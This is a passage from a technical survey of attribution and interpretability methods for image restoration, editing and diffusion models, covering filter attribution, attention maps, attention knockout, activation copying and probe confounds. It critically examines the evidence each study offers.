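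A "harmful" patch here is one that is worse than a random patch of another photograph. The maps depend heavily on the source of the replacement patches. Two photograph collections gave nearly the same maps, but replacements from the input picture itself gave completely different ones. The percentages also count tiny effects alongside large ones. Because the method replaces one patch at a time, it can miss redundancy. If two windows show the same pattern, replacing either one may change nothing, even though replacing both would change the output.

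LAM uses gradients, which measure how the network responds to very small changes in the input, so Hu and colleagues undersell it when they present their method as causal and LAM as merely correlational. The two methods also produce maps with very similar shapes. The more important difference is that patch replacement shows which regions made the output more accurate. To do this, it needs the true picture, which doesn't exist for an edit such as "make her smile".

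### Filters for blur and filters for noise

Researchers can also attribute an output to parts of the network. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution*, looked for the filters that remove blur and those that remove noise. A filter here is the small grid of weights that connects one input map to one output map, a narrower meaning than in the earlier description of a unit. Each unit has many of these filters.

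The method compares two versions of a network. Xie and colleagues first trained a baseline to enlarge clean pictures, then fine-tuned it to handle blur and noise as well. Integrated gradients can then run between the two sets of weights instead of between two pictures. For baseline weights $\bar\theta$, fine-tuned weights $\theta$ and squared error $\mathcal{L}$ against the true picture, the score of weight $i$ on picture $x$ is

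$$\text{FAIG}_i(x) = (\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\bar\theta+\alpha(\theta-\bar\theta),\,x)}{\partial \theta_i}\,d\alpha$$

A weight scores high if changing it from its old value to its new one changed the error a lot. To find filters specific to blur, the researchers average the size of this score over blurry pictures and subtract the average over noisy versions of the same pictures. The labels are certain to be correct because they added the blur and noise themselves.

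They then took the top 1% of filters and put back the baseline's filters in the same places. Deleting filters outright would have caused severe artifacts, while the baseline's filters come from a working network. With the 1% for blur replaced, the network stopped removing blur but still removed noise, and the reverse held for the noise filters. The table shows how much the output changed (mean squared error of image gradients, × 10⁻³) for four ways of choosing the filters:

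| How the 1% was chosen | Blurry pictures | Noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| FAIG | 6.68 | 6.62 |
| Integrated gradients along a path between inputs | 4.31 | 4.22 |
| Largest change in weights | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| At random | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The filters that changed most during fine-tuning mattered very little. This substitution test provides some of the better causal evidence in the field because it includes a random control and shows that one function can fail while the other still works.

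To test whether the locations of the filters matter, Xie and colleagues then retrained only 1% of the baseline's filters. For blur, retraining the filters in the blur locations closed 47% of the gap between retraining random filters and retraining the whole network. For noise, the corresponding figure was only 23%, so the evidence that location matters is much stronger for blur.

The filters a network relies on most for a picture also indicate whether the picture is noisy or blurred. Xie and colleagues compared each picture's top filters with the known sets and identified noise with 98% accuracy and blur with 96%. But the published formula for scoring filters requires the clean original of the picture, so this result confirms that the filters are specific but doesn't provide a practical detector. The experiments also used only one strength of blur and one of noise, in two convolutional networks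 without attention.

In *Discovering Distinctive "Semantics" in Super-Resolution Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) examined activations instead of weights. They ran clean, blurred and noisy versions of the same pictures through SRGAN, a network trained only to enlarge clean pictures, and projected its deep activations onto a two-dimensional plot. The points formed one cluster for each degradation, regardless of what the pictures showed. A classifier given similarly degraded pictures still grouped them by object.

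This pattern depends on the network's design and training. The three-layer network of Dong and colleagues didn't show it. A deeper network trained on squared error showed it only when the enlarged input was added to the output at the end, so the network computed only the difference. Under adversarial training, the clusters appeared with or without this step.

Liu and colleagues also fitted what amounts to a linear probe to SRGAN's activations, which classified the type of distortion with a precision of 0.96. Handcrafted image statistics scored 0.89, so most of this information is easy to get from the image without the network. The clusters don't show that content is missing from the activations either, because a plot like this displays the largest differences, and a difference in content, such as a smile, could be smaller.

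When a restoration network is probed for facial attributes, a probe for smiling may detect blur instead of the smile if the smiling portraits in the probe set are slightly blurrier than the others.

### Attention between a reference image and an output

In many diffusion models, the reference image influences the output through cross-attention, in which the model computes a weight for every reference patch at each output patch. Park and Jang (2025), in *I2AM*, add up these weights over all denoising steps, attention heads (parallel copies of the attention computation) and layers. They applied this to image-to-image diffusion models for inpainting, super-resolution and virtual try-on, which combines separate photographs of a person and a garment into an image of the person wearing it.

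Park and Jang make one map for the reference and one for the output. The reference map shows which reference patches received the most attention. The output map is meant to show which output patches the reference influenced most. The model scales each output patch's weights to sum to 1, so their totals are all equal and can't show this. Park and Jang therefore scale the same raw scores the other way, so that each reference patch's weights sum to 1 over the output.

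For example, suppose output patch A has raw scores of 2 and 0 for two reference patches, and output patch B has 0 and 0. Scaling over the output gives A an average of 0.69 and B an average of 0.31, so A appears to depend more on the reference. Now add 3 to both of A's scores. The model's own weights for A stay the same, because they depend only on the difference between the two scores, so this layer computes the same result. But A's average in the map rises to 0.97. The output map can therefore change when the model's behavior doesn't, which makes it a questionable measure of influence.

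Other maps show each layer, head or step separately. In the try-on models, early layers carried basic colors and later ones carried details such as logos and buttons. A more specific map shows which parts of the reference a single output patch attended to. This map uses the model's own weights, so the objection above doesn't apply to it.

Park and Jang also score how well a map $M$ matches a mask $x$ that marks the garment, or the area to fill in. The Inpainting Mask Attention Consistency Score (IMACS) is the average attention inside the mask minus $\lambda$ times the average outside it, with $\lambda = 3$:

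$$\text{IMACS} = \frac{\sum M\odot x}{\sum x} - \lambda\,\frac{\sum M\odot(1-x)}{\sum (1-x)}$$

A map that averages 0.5 inside and 0.1 outside scores 0.2. The table gives the scores for the output map next to four standard measures of try-on quality. FID is the Fréchet distance, KID is a related statistic, LPIPS measures perceptual difference and SSIM measures structural similarity. Higher values are better only for SSIM.

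| Model | IMACS | FID | KID | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableVITON | 0.308 | 10.68 | 0.0064 | 0.082 | 0.863 |
| Custom model, refined | 0.222 | 11.54 | 0.0022 | 0.096 | 0.864 |
| Custom model | 0.083 | 11.66 | 0.0042 | 0.102 | 0.840 |
| DCI-VTON | 0.079 | 13.10 | 0.0334 | 0.082 | 0.861 |

The clear relationship that Park and Jang see between IMACS and performance is hard to establish with four models, and only FID ranks them in the same order as IMACS. DCI-VTON, for example, has the lowest IMACS but the second-best LPIPS. The refined model is a better test because it is the custom model retrained with extra losses that concentrate and align its attention. All four quality measures improved, though FID only slightly. Aligning the attention may have helped, but the comparison can't separate its effect from other effects of the retraining.

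Another test compared a box drawn around the most attended area in generated pictures with the object's true position. The average overlap (IoU) was 0.24, against 0.20 for random boxes and 0.18 for a box around the whole picture. The attention maps contain some information about where the object is, but not much.

### How much attention editors give the reference

In editors such as FLUX.2, each output token divides its attention among the reference tokens and all the others. In *Mind the RefGAP*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention the reference gets in seven editors. For each output token, they computed the share of attention that goes to reference tokens, then averaged this share over the region to be edited. They compared the average with the share the reference would get if attention were uniform, which is its share of all tokens.

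Their correction, RefGAP, raises the reference's attention scores for the edited region and lowers them elsewhere. In the edited region, it adds 0.6 × log(1/ρ) to each score, where ρ is the measured share. At a share of 0.7%, this multiplies the reference's weight by about 20 and raises the share to 12%. The last column shows how similar the generated face is to the correct one in head swapping.

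| Editor | Share of tokens | Share of attention | Ratio | Face similarity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoomVideo | 3.1% | 0.7% | 0.22 | 0.61 → 0.67 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base | 28.6% | 6.4% | 0.22 | 0.59 → 0.80 |
| OmniGen2 | 32.7% | 7.8% | 0.24 | 0.21 → 0.69 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 33.2% | 9.9% | 0.30 | 0.61 → 0.72 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 28.6% | 9.9% | 0.35 | 0.73 → 0.79 |
| VACE | 3.3% | 5.9% | 1.79 | 0.41 → 0.73 |

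In five of these six editors, the reference gets less attention than it would under uniform weights. The seventh, JoyAI-Video-Edit, has no fixed share of tokens to compare with, but its face similarity also rose. The correction is an intervention, so it shows that attention to the reference affects whose face appears in the output.

The amount of attention predicts the amount of influence poorly. LoomVideo and FLUX.2-klein-base have the same attention ratio, but FLUX.2-klein-base gained almost four times as much from the correction. VACE already gave the reference more than its uniform share of attention and still improved a great deal. Wang and colleagues say they don't use the share to predict failures or gains.

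In the most striking case, Qwen-Image-Edit gave the reference less than a third of the uniform share in the edited region, yet 58% of its head-swap outputs before the correction were near-copies of the reference image. Averaging over all layers and steps may hide a few layers that matter most. The measured share may also leave out what this editor receives from the reference through its text stream.

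Stronger attention also made facial pose and expression less accurate in several editors, probably because the correction can't separate a person's identity from the pose in the reference. In background replacement, the similarity of Qwen-Image-Edit's output to the reference scene fell from 0.30 to 0.04, and Wang and colleagues couldn't find out why.

### Maps as evidence of cause

*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) calls attention maps a useful attribution signal for text-to-image models, though not true object masks. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) finds that attention maps from an early step of a text-to-image model can predict whether an object will be generated properly. But the maps can predict a failure without causing it.

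Attention weight does not reliably measure influence. A token with a large weight contributes almost nothing to the result if its value vector is near zero. Tokens also exchange information in the first few layers, so a later token at the position of a shirt's collar may contain the color of the sleeve. Gradients avoid the first problem, but they describe the effect of small changes around particular inputs, and those inputs may be unlike anything the model normally receives.

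Agreement with a mask doesn't show that a map is faithful to the model. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), a study of image classifiers, points out that a map can fall on the object while the model relies on the background. A faithful map can also miss the object if the model uses the context. IMACS has this limitation because it gives a try-on map a higher score for covering the garment, whether or not the model used the garment as the map indicates.

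One way to check an attribution map is to replace the model's trained weights with random ones. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), the map should then change, because the weights hold everything the model has learned. If it stays the same, it may only reflect edges in the input. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the test pictures. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, a method could highlight that object and give a clearly different map for a random network. Image-editing models would allow a similar test, using a reference image of a red cup and a blue plate and an instruction to copy only the cup's color.

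The other main check is to alter the highlighted pixels and see whether the output changes. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, apply this check to segmentation networks, which label every pixel and so resemble image-to-image models more than classifiers do. They found that methods whose maps better identify the pixels that matter tend to be less stable under small disturbances, a trade-off that isn't visible in the maps themselves. Combining gradients with the measured effects of changing whole regions made the maps more faithful but required more computation.

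For a try-on model, the equivalent test would be to paint over the most attended parts of the garment and compare the change in the output with the change from painting over random parts of the same size. This would show only that those parts matter. To find out which route the information took through the model, researchers have to block attention between particular groups of tokens.

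## Blocking and swapping information inside an editing model

Attention maps such as I2AM's show which reference patches an output patch attends to, but in FLUX.2 reference information may also reach the output through the text tokens. Ge and colleagues intervened on both routes in FLUX.2-klein-9B to find out which carries a color, a style or a person's identity.

### Edits that never name the property

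The experiment has 2,875 edits in five families:

| Family | Edits | Reference image | What the instruction asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color transfer | 320 | One of 8 plain colors | An object "in this color" |
| Style transfer | 900 | A drawn or photographed person or animal | A photograph of the subject in a new scene |
| Human customization | 140 | One of 10 real people | The same person in a new scene |
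| Object addition | 789 | A photograph of a place | A new object, such as a lamp post |
| Object removal | 726 | A photograph of a place | The same place without some object |

None of the instructions names the property under study. The style instructions even ask for "a photograph", so a cartoon capybara in the output appears despite the instruction. For the photographs of places, Claude Opus 4.7 chose objects that wouldn't reveal the location, so it could not propose a "lava plume" for a picture of a volcano.

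### Three interventions

In their decoding method, T2I Lens, Ge and colleagues run an edit and save the text tokens' activations partway through the network. They then start a new generation with no reference image and an empty prompt, and replace its text input with the saved activations. Anything in the new picture that resembles the reference must have come from those activations.

Attention blocking, also called attention knockout, prevents one group of tokens from attending to another in every layer. Blocking the text tokens' attention to the reference leaves only the direct route from the reference to the output, while blocking the output tokens' attention to the reference leaves only the route through the text.

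The third method, activation copying, uses two edits, a source and a target, with the same instruction but different references and starting noise. During the target edit, Ge and colleagues overwrite the text tokens' activations with those from the source edit. If the source reference is red and the target reference is blue, a red couch in the target edit means the text tokens carried the color.

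They also repeated the blocking and copying on parts of the text sequence. FLUX.2 fills up short instructions with padding tokens to reach a standard length, so the sequence consists of instruction tokens and padding. These are the percentages of edits with each result:

| Intervention and result | Color | Style | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding text tokens: property appears | 100.0 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
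| Blocking reference to text: property lost | 86.2 | 97.3 | 45.6 |
| Same, padding tokens only | 70.0 | 62.9 | 16.7 |
| Same, instruction tokens only | 5.0 | 27.6 | 7.8 |
| Blocking reference to output: property lost | 13.4 | 16.4 | 76.7 |
| Copying text tokens: property transfers | 92.0 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| Same, padding tokens only | 85.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| Same, instruction tokens only | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

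### Color and style travel through the text

The three methods agree for color and style. The text tokens contain the property, the output usually loses it when these tokens can't attend to the reference, and copying them usually transfers it. The copying result is especially strong because the output tokens could still attend directly to the target's own reference, a blue square, yet the copied text tokens overrode it in 92% of cases.

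The 100% for decoding color isn't comparable with the 91.8% for style, because Ge and colleagues used a variant of the method for the color edits. The standard version gave only a faint tinge of the reference color, so they chose the variant that showed the color most clearly. It takes the activations from a later layer, puts them back into the same layer of the new generation and runs a single denoising step. The color is still evidently in the text tokens.

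Decoding also recovered some feature of the setting in 76.8% of the object additions and 69.0% of the removals. The standard was low, since any color, texture, shape or layout from the reference counted if it was missing from an image generated from the instruction alone.

A further test combined both kinds of blocking. Up to a chosen layer, Ge and colleagues blocked only the reference's direct route to the output, so it could still influence the text tokens. After that layer, they cut the reference off from everything, so its information could reach the output only through the text tokens. In the examples shown, a green chair lost its color when the cutoff came early and kept it when the cutoff came after the tenth single-stream block (one of the later blocks, in which text and image tokens share weights). A cartoon style survived cutoffs from as early as the eighth double-stream block,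 where text and image tokens still have separate weights. Decoding first showed each property clearly at these same layers. The test is good, but the evidence consists of example images, with no success rates.

The padding tokens hold most of the information about color and style. Copying them alone transferred both almost as often as copying the whole text sequence. Copying the instruction tokens did almost nothing, so probing only those tokens would have missed the color.

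Color information also seems to have backup routes. Blocking the padding tokens destroyed the color in 70.0% of edits, blocking the instruction tokens destroyed it in 5.0%, and blocking both destroyed it in 86.2%. The last figure is more than the sum of the other two, so in some edits either group could supply the color when the other was blocked. Ge and colleagues suggest that information may move to the instruction tokens when the padding is blocked. Even with all the text tokens blocked, about one color edit in seven kept its color, presumably through the direct route.

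### Identity depends on both routes

In Ge and colleagues' own table, blocking the text route destroyed the person's identity in 45.6% of edits, compared with 76.7% for the direct route. The direct route matters more, but the text route also has a large effect. This contradicts their conclusion that identity skips the text tokens entirely, and their statement that blocking the text route "barely changes it".

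Noise in the judging also can't explain most of the 45.6%. When only the instruction tokens were blocked, the same judge, asked the same question, reported lost identity in 7.8% of edits, so errors of that kind could account for only a few points.

The published intervals imply that each percentage is based on 90 edits, which matches the ten people with nine individual instructions each. The two percentages add up to 122%, so if these are the same 90 edits, at least 22% of them lost the person's identity under each block separately and therefore needed both routes.

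This could fit with the 0.0% for decoding and the 0.7% for copying if the text tokens carry general traits instead of a particular face. In one decoded picture, a man reading a newspaper was Asian, like the man in the reference, but was a different person. When Ge and colleagues blocked the text route for a portrait of a girl, she became younger and her shirt changed color. Without such traits, the direct route might produce a similar face that belongs to someone else.

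Alternatively, the text tokens may help the model find the right person. If an instruction mentions "the man in this image", the text tokens may need to attend to the reference image to connect those words with a particular area. They could then be necessary for identity without containing a face that anyone could decode or copy.

The copying test can't rule out that the text tokens contain some of the face either. The target reference stays attached, so the output tokens can still get the target's face directly from it, and the copied text tokens would have to override that information. Copying the text tokens while blocking this direct route would better test what they can contribute.

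### The judge

Every percentage in the table is a share of yes-or-no verdicts by Claude Opus 4.7, which compared the reference with the pictures from each edit. When the text route was blocked, the judge was asked whether the property had been lost, and when the direct route was blocked, it was asked whether the property was still there. It was instructed to answer no if it couldn't tell.

An unclear picture therefore counted as "kept" under the text block and as "lost" under the direct block. This understates the importance of the text route and overstates that of the direct route. The bias works against the paper's conclusion for color and style, where the true contrast could be larger, but favors it for identity, where the true gap may be smaller than the reported 45.6% versus 76.7%.

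The intervals around the identity figures, about 36% to 56% for the text route and 67% to 84% for the direct route, are also too narrow. They assume the 90 edits are independent, but only ten people appear in them. If two of those faces are unusually hard for the model to reproduce, 18 edits will be affected at once.

A face recognition network would measure identity better than a general-purpose model, because it gives a graded similarity score that is computed the same way for every condition. Wang and colleagues used one to score their head swaps.

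### One model family, and a parallel in another

All of this comes from FLUX.2. In Qwen-Image-Edit, the text tokens contain the reference's content from the start, but researchers could still block each route and see which properties disappear.

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related finding for Qwen-Image, the text-to-image model on which that editor is built. Qwen-Image's text encoder places each prompt inside a fixed chat format, and five formatting tokens remain after the prompt. The paper found that these tokens contain little information about the prompt when they enter the image model, since replacing them with an average over 100 other prompts left most pictures nearly unchanged. Yet on short prompts, they received 76% of the attention that image tokens gave to the text.

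Li and colleagues then blocked attention in a simple test with the prompt "An apple". The apple remained when the formatting tokens couldn't attend to the prompt, but it disappeared once they were blocked from attending to the image tokens in the first two layers. The formatting tokens apparently got the object's identity from the image being generated, much as the padding tokens in FLUX.2 get color from a reference.

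Another experiment by Li and colleagues makes it less certain how much the model depends on the formatting tokens. They switched off 288 of the model's 1,440 attention heads during the last 80% of the denoising steps and measured how often the picture matched the prompt. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.6% when they chose the heads that attend most to the formatting tokens, and to 51.3% when they chose heads at random. Heads that attend to the formatting tokens therefore matter less than average in those steps. They may matter more in the early steps, when the model determines which object to draw, but the experiment didn't switch off any heads then.

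### Forcing attention onto the reference

Blocking reduces attention to zero. *Copying as Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the opposite extreme in FLUX.1 Kontext, with the aim of protecting photographs from malicious editing.

For each output token, attention is divided among the text, the other output tokens and the reference. Call the three shares $a$, $b$ and $r$, which add up to 1. Removing attention to the reference and forcing all of it onto the reference change them as follows:

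$$\text{remove: } \left(\frac{a}{a+b},\; \frac{b}{a+b},\; 0\right) \qquad\qquad \text{force: } (0,\,0,\,1)$$

If a token gives 30% of its attention to the text, 60% to the output and 10% to the reference, blocking the reference changes the shares to 33%, 67% and 0%. Blocking one source therefore also increases the token's attention to the others, including the text instruction.

Abdel Magid and colleagues applied each change to the first block of the network, then to more of the early blocks. With removal, the model still produced plausible pictures that followed the instruction, but forcing turned the output into a copy of the reference as it covered more blocks. On ten photographs, a score for how well the picture matched a description of the edit stayed high under removal and dropped under forcing.

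They repeated the comparison with a plain black reference as a control. Forcing produced a black picture, while removal let the model draw what the instruction described. The model can therefore follow such instructions without any useful reference, so a successful-looking edit after removal doesn't show that the model used the photograph. Forcing reproduces whatever the reference contains, even when it looks nothing like a normal photograph. They show the black-reference results only as example pictures.

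The removal was also far from complete. According to *Token Pruning for In-Context Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), FLUX.1 Kontext has 19 double-stream layers and 38 single-stream layers. Abdel Magid and colleagues changed only double-stream blocks, so at least two thirds of the layers still had access to the reference. Ge and colleagues blocked every layer of their model, which is a much stronger test of whether the direct route is needed. The score that stayed high under removal also measures how well the output matches a description, so it could miss a change in the person's face.

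The defense makes faint changes to a photograph that raise the model's attention to it in a few early blocks. On synthetic full-body photographs, this cut the share of successful edits from 81.6% to 5.1%. Changes that lowered attention in the same blocks barely helped, leaving 80.7% of edits successful. But an earlier defense, DeContext, which lowers attention in 26 of the later, single-stream blocks, reduced success to 24.9%. Lowering attention in the right layers can evidently disrupt an edit.

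There is some doubt that the protected photographs make the model copy them. If they did, the face in the output should closely match the original. Average face similarity was 0.78 for edits of unprotected photographs and only 0.27 with the defense. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe the outputs as often being lossy copies, but these scores suggest that much of the facial likeness is lost. The faint changes to the photographs may also be disrupting the model in other ways.

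Wang and colleagues' correction falls between the extremes and made faces more accurate. For some editors, it covered only the second half of the network. More attention to the reference can therefore improve an edit, but too much can prevent it, a pattern that an experiment testing only the extremes would miss.

### What keys and values carry

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines the attention weight, which sets how much of the second token's value the first receives. In *StyleComposer*, Lee, Kang and Ahn (2026) tested which properties of a picture these lists carry. They used Flux, a text-to-image model that takes no reference image, and added a reference image's keys and values to its attention layers.

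They tried nine references with five prompts and two random seeds, which gives 90 pictures per condition. They compared each output with its reference on color (the overall palette), texture (brushwork and grain) and structure (the layout in depth). The score for each property is the fraction of the distance to the reference that the addition closed. For example, if the difference in color falls from 10 to 6, the score is 0.4. A score of 1 would be a perfect match, and a negative score means that the output moved away from the reference. The last column is the CLIP similarity between the picture and the prompt.

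| What Lee and colleagues added or replaced | Color | Texture | Structure | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.243 |
| Reference keys only | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.242 |
| Reference values only | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.121 |
| Keys and values | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.202 |
| Keys and values, keys shuffled | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.211 |
| Keys and values, value statistics matched | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.230 |
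| Queries replaced | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.127 |

Keys alone had almost no effect, because in that condition the values were copies of the model's own. Values alone had a large effect, but they also halved the match with the prompt. In the example shown, the reference replaced the requested scene.

The two altered versions are more informative. Shuffling the keys, which breaks the match between each key and its value, eliminated texture transfer but left about 70% of the color transfer. Texture, unlike color, evidently depends on the right value reaching the right place. Matching the mean and spread of the reference values to those of the image being generated removed the color transfer but left nearly half of the texture transfer.

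No component affected only one property. Replacing the queries affected structure most, but it changed color and texture almost as much and made the image follow the prompt far less closely. Lee and colleagues therefore placed extra restrictions on each component in their style-mixing method.

These measurements don't depend on an AI judge, which is an advantage over the FLUX.2 study. But the model never learned to use a reference supplied this way, so an editor trained with reference images may use its keys and values differently.

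### Removing, adding and replacing

The studies appear to disagree about color. Lee and colleagues transferred a palette using the keys and values of a reference's image tokens. In FLUX.2, output tokens can read such keys and values directly, but blocking that route destroyed the color in only 13.4% of edits.

The results are compatible because adding something tests whether it can produce an effect, while removing it tests whether the model needs it. A reference's keys and values can carry color, but FLUX.2 usually doesn't need the direct route because the text tokens supply the color.

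If removing a part changes nothing, another part may have compensated, so the removed part could still contribute in normal use. A large effect can also mislead, because zeroing a part may damage the picture, as steering sparse features can. A random removal of the same size is therefore again a useful control.

Even when an addition succeeds, the model may never use the added part in ordinary edits. For example, forcing attention onto the reference made FLUX.1 Kontext copy it, but this doesn't mean that ordinary edits come from copying. An addition may also fail because something else was missing, as with the reference keys added without reference values.

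Replacing activations with those from another run tests whether information that differs between the two runs passes through a given part of the model. It can't detect information the runs share. If both references were green, copying the text tokens' activations would leave the chair green even if those tokens carried the color. The copied activations are realistic on their own, since the model computed them, but the combination may not be. For example, text tokens that carry red would rarely occur alongside a blue reference in normal use.

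To trace a smile in an editor's output, a researcher could start with a smiling reference and copy in the text tokens from an edit of the same person with a neutral expression. If the smile fades, the text tokens carried at least part of it. If it remains, the researcher would next repeat the copying with the direct route blocked.

### Scoring many parts at once

All these experiments change a few large routes, but a network also has thousands of filters and billions of weights. Testing those one at a time misses backups, as does replacing input patches one at a time. For example, if filters A and B can each produce a smile on their own, blocking either one leaves the smile in place, so both score zero.

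Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, proposed component attribution, which removes many random parts at the same time. After each removal, they record the model's output for one picture. A linear regression then finds a score for each part that best predicts the results:

$$f(C') \approx b + \sum_{i\,\notin\, C'} s_i$$

Here $C'$ is the set of parts switched off, $f(C')$ is the model's output without them, $s_i$ is the score of part $i$ and $b$ is a constant. The prediction is the sum of the scores of the parts still on.

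In the example with two filters, suppose the output is 1 if at least one is on and 0 if both are off. If the experiment switches each filter off half of the time, the regression gives A and B a score of 0.5 each and sets $b$ to 0.25. It predicts 1.25 with both on, 0.75 with one on and 0.25 with neither, while the true values are 1, 1 and 0. The scores now show that both filters matter, but a sum can't represent that either one alone is enough.

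A backup's score also depends on how many parts each test removes. If each filter is off only 5% of the time, the two are rarely off together and their scores fall to 0.05, so a filter with a low score may still be a backup.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. In one with 22,720 filters, they removed a random 5% at a time, 100,000 times for each picture. The method's scores predicted the effect of new random removals with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for scores from removing one filter at a time. They also warn that "ablation is not removal" because setting weights to zero shifts the activations away from their normal range, and the scores describe the effects of that shift.

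### From classifiers to a diffusion model

A diffusion model runs its network many times to make one picture, so 100,000 removals per concept would be very expensive. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, used a shortcut for the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.4. They treat each weight $\theta_i$ as a separate part and estimate its score from a gradient:

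$$s_i \approx \theta_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i}$$

$J$ measures how strongly the model expresses a concept. When the goal is to erase a concept, $J$ is the difference between the noise the network predicts with the concept in the prompt and the noise it predicts with an empty prompt. If a weight is 0.2 and $J$ rises by 3 per unit of that weight, setting the weight to zero should lower $J$ by about 0.6.

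This is much faster, but it loses part of the original idea, because the gradient describes small changes around the intact network and so approximates the effect of removing each weight alone. In the two-filter example, both gradients would be zero. Shah and colleagues had tested the same formula as a baseline, and their regression predicted the effects of removals better. However, Nguyen and colleagues report a good correlation between predicted and actual changes in $J$ when they removed small random sets of weights.

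Nguyen and colleagues tested the scores by setting 0.1% of the weights to zero for each of ten objects and having a classifier check the generated pictures. For churches, recognition fell from 76.2% to 1.6%, while the average for the other nine objects fell only from 78.4% to 73.5%. The model could still generate the other objects, so it wasn't simply broken, although some of the weights evidently contributed to more than one concept.

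Some weights had negative scores, meaning they suppressed the concept. Removing the most negative ones raised recognition of churches from 76.2% to 93.8% and of cassette players, which the model draws badly, from 7.2% to 27.6%. A method that identifies only the parts that produce a concept would have missed these weights.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried scaling up the suppressing weights instead of removing the ones that help. These are the average recognition rates over the ten objects:

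| Change to the weights | Erased object | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Helpful weights set to zero | 1.6% | 70.4% |
| Suppressing weights × 1.5 | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Suppressing weights × 2 | 3.5% | 70.6% |
| Suppressing weights × 3 | 0.2% | 35.8% |

Doubling the suppressing weights worked about as well as removing the helpful ones, but multiplying the suppressing weights by 1.5 had no effect. Testing only that strength would have wrongly suggested that they play no role. A linear model would predict half the effect of doubling. Recognition rates need not change linearly with $J$, but a jump from no effect to almost complete erasure is a reason not to use the scores to predict the effects of large changes.

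To apply the method to an editing model, one would choose a different $J$, such as a smile classifier's score for the output when the reference shows a smile and the instruction doesn't mention it. One could then compare the highest-scoring weights with those that produce a smile from a written prompt. If the two sets differ, findings about smiles in text-to-image models would be little help in explaining how an editor preserves a smile.

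## How far a result from one category carries

Nearly all the evidence on smiles, beards and steeples comes from image sets that each cover a single category. A result from one of these sets may not hold for other images, because correlations within the set can produce it and because the same feature can have a different effect in another kind of image.

### Two attributes that go together

Suppose a probe set has 1,000 portraits in which smiling and lipstick agree 80% of the time:

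| | Lipstick | No lipstick |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 400 | 100 |
| Not smiling | 100 | 400 |

A probe that detects only lipstick will be right about smiling in 800 of the 1,000 portraits, or 80%, with no information about smiles. Held-out pictures don't expose the problem, because lipstick and smiling are correlated in them too. If a researcher balances the set by cutting every group to 100, the same probe is right in 200 of 400 portraits, or 50%, which is chance. It scores 0% on the 200 portraits with only one of the two attributes.

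Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found this pattern in text models. They trained classifiers on data that gave the models no reason to represent a concept, such as whether a sentence contains a negation, and then probed for it. When the concept label matched the task label in half of the examples, the probe scored about 50%. The score rose as the labels matched more often, so an unbalanced set would have suggested that the model represented the concept.

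Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee a clean direction. Suppose a layer has one number for smiling and one for lipstick, and the probe set has equal numbers of four kinds of portrait:

| Portrait | Smile number | Lipstick number |
|---|---|---|
| Faint smile, lipstick | 1 | 1 |
| Broad smile, no lipstick | 3 | −1 |
| Slight frown, no lipstick | −1 | −1 |
| Deep frown, lipstick | −3 | 1 |

The smile number alone classifies every portrait correctly. But a support vector machine, the kind of probe InterFaceGAN uses, is trained to leave the widest gap between the two groups. The nearest portraits are 1 unit from the boundary with weights of (1, 0), while all four are 1.41 units away with weights of (0.71, 0.71). The probe therefore gives lipstick as much weight as smiling. Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the second attribute also separates the examples nearest the boundary.

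This set is balanced, so equal counts don't prevent the problem. Subtracting the average unsmiling portrait from the average smiling one would work better here, giving (4, 0), a pure smile direction. But in the first set, the same subtraction would mix in lipstick, because 80% of the smiling faces wear it, compared with 20% of the unsmiling ones.

Correlation also undermines amnesic probing, which removes a probe's direction to see whether the model's behavior changes. Kumar and colleagues repeatedly removed a concept from text classifiers that didn't use it. Accuracy on the main task still fell to chance unless the probe set was balanced, because the probes had removed features that the task needed. So if removing a "smile" direction changes a face model's output, that direction may have contained features other than smiling.

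### Balancing, matched pairs and rare combinations

A researcher can balance only a few attributes at a time, because CelebA's 40 attributes have about a trillion possible combinations, far more than the dataset has photographs. Balancing also can't control for attributes that have no labels.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested this on object classifiers (using the COCO dataset) and action classifiers (using imSitu). They balanced the training images so that each label appeared equally often with men and women, then trained a second network to predict the person's gender from either the true labels or the classifier's outputs.

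| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Gender guessed from true labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Gender guessed from classifier outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Bias amplification (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

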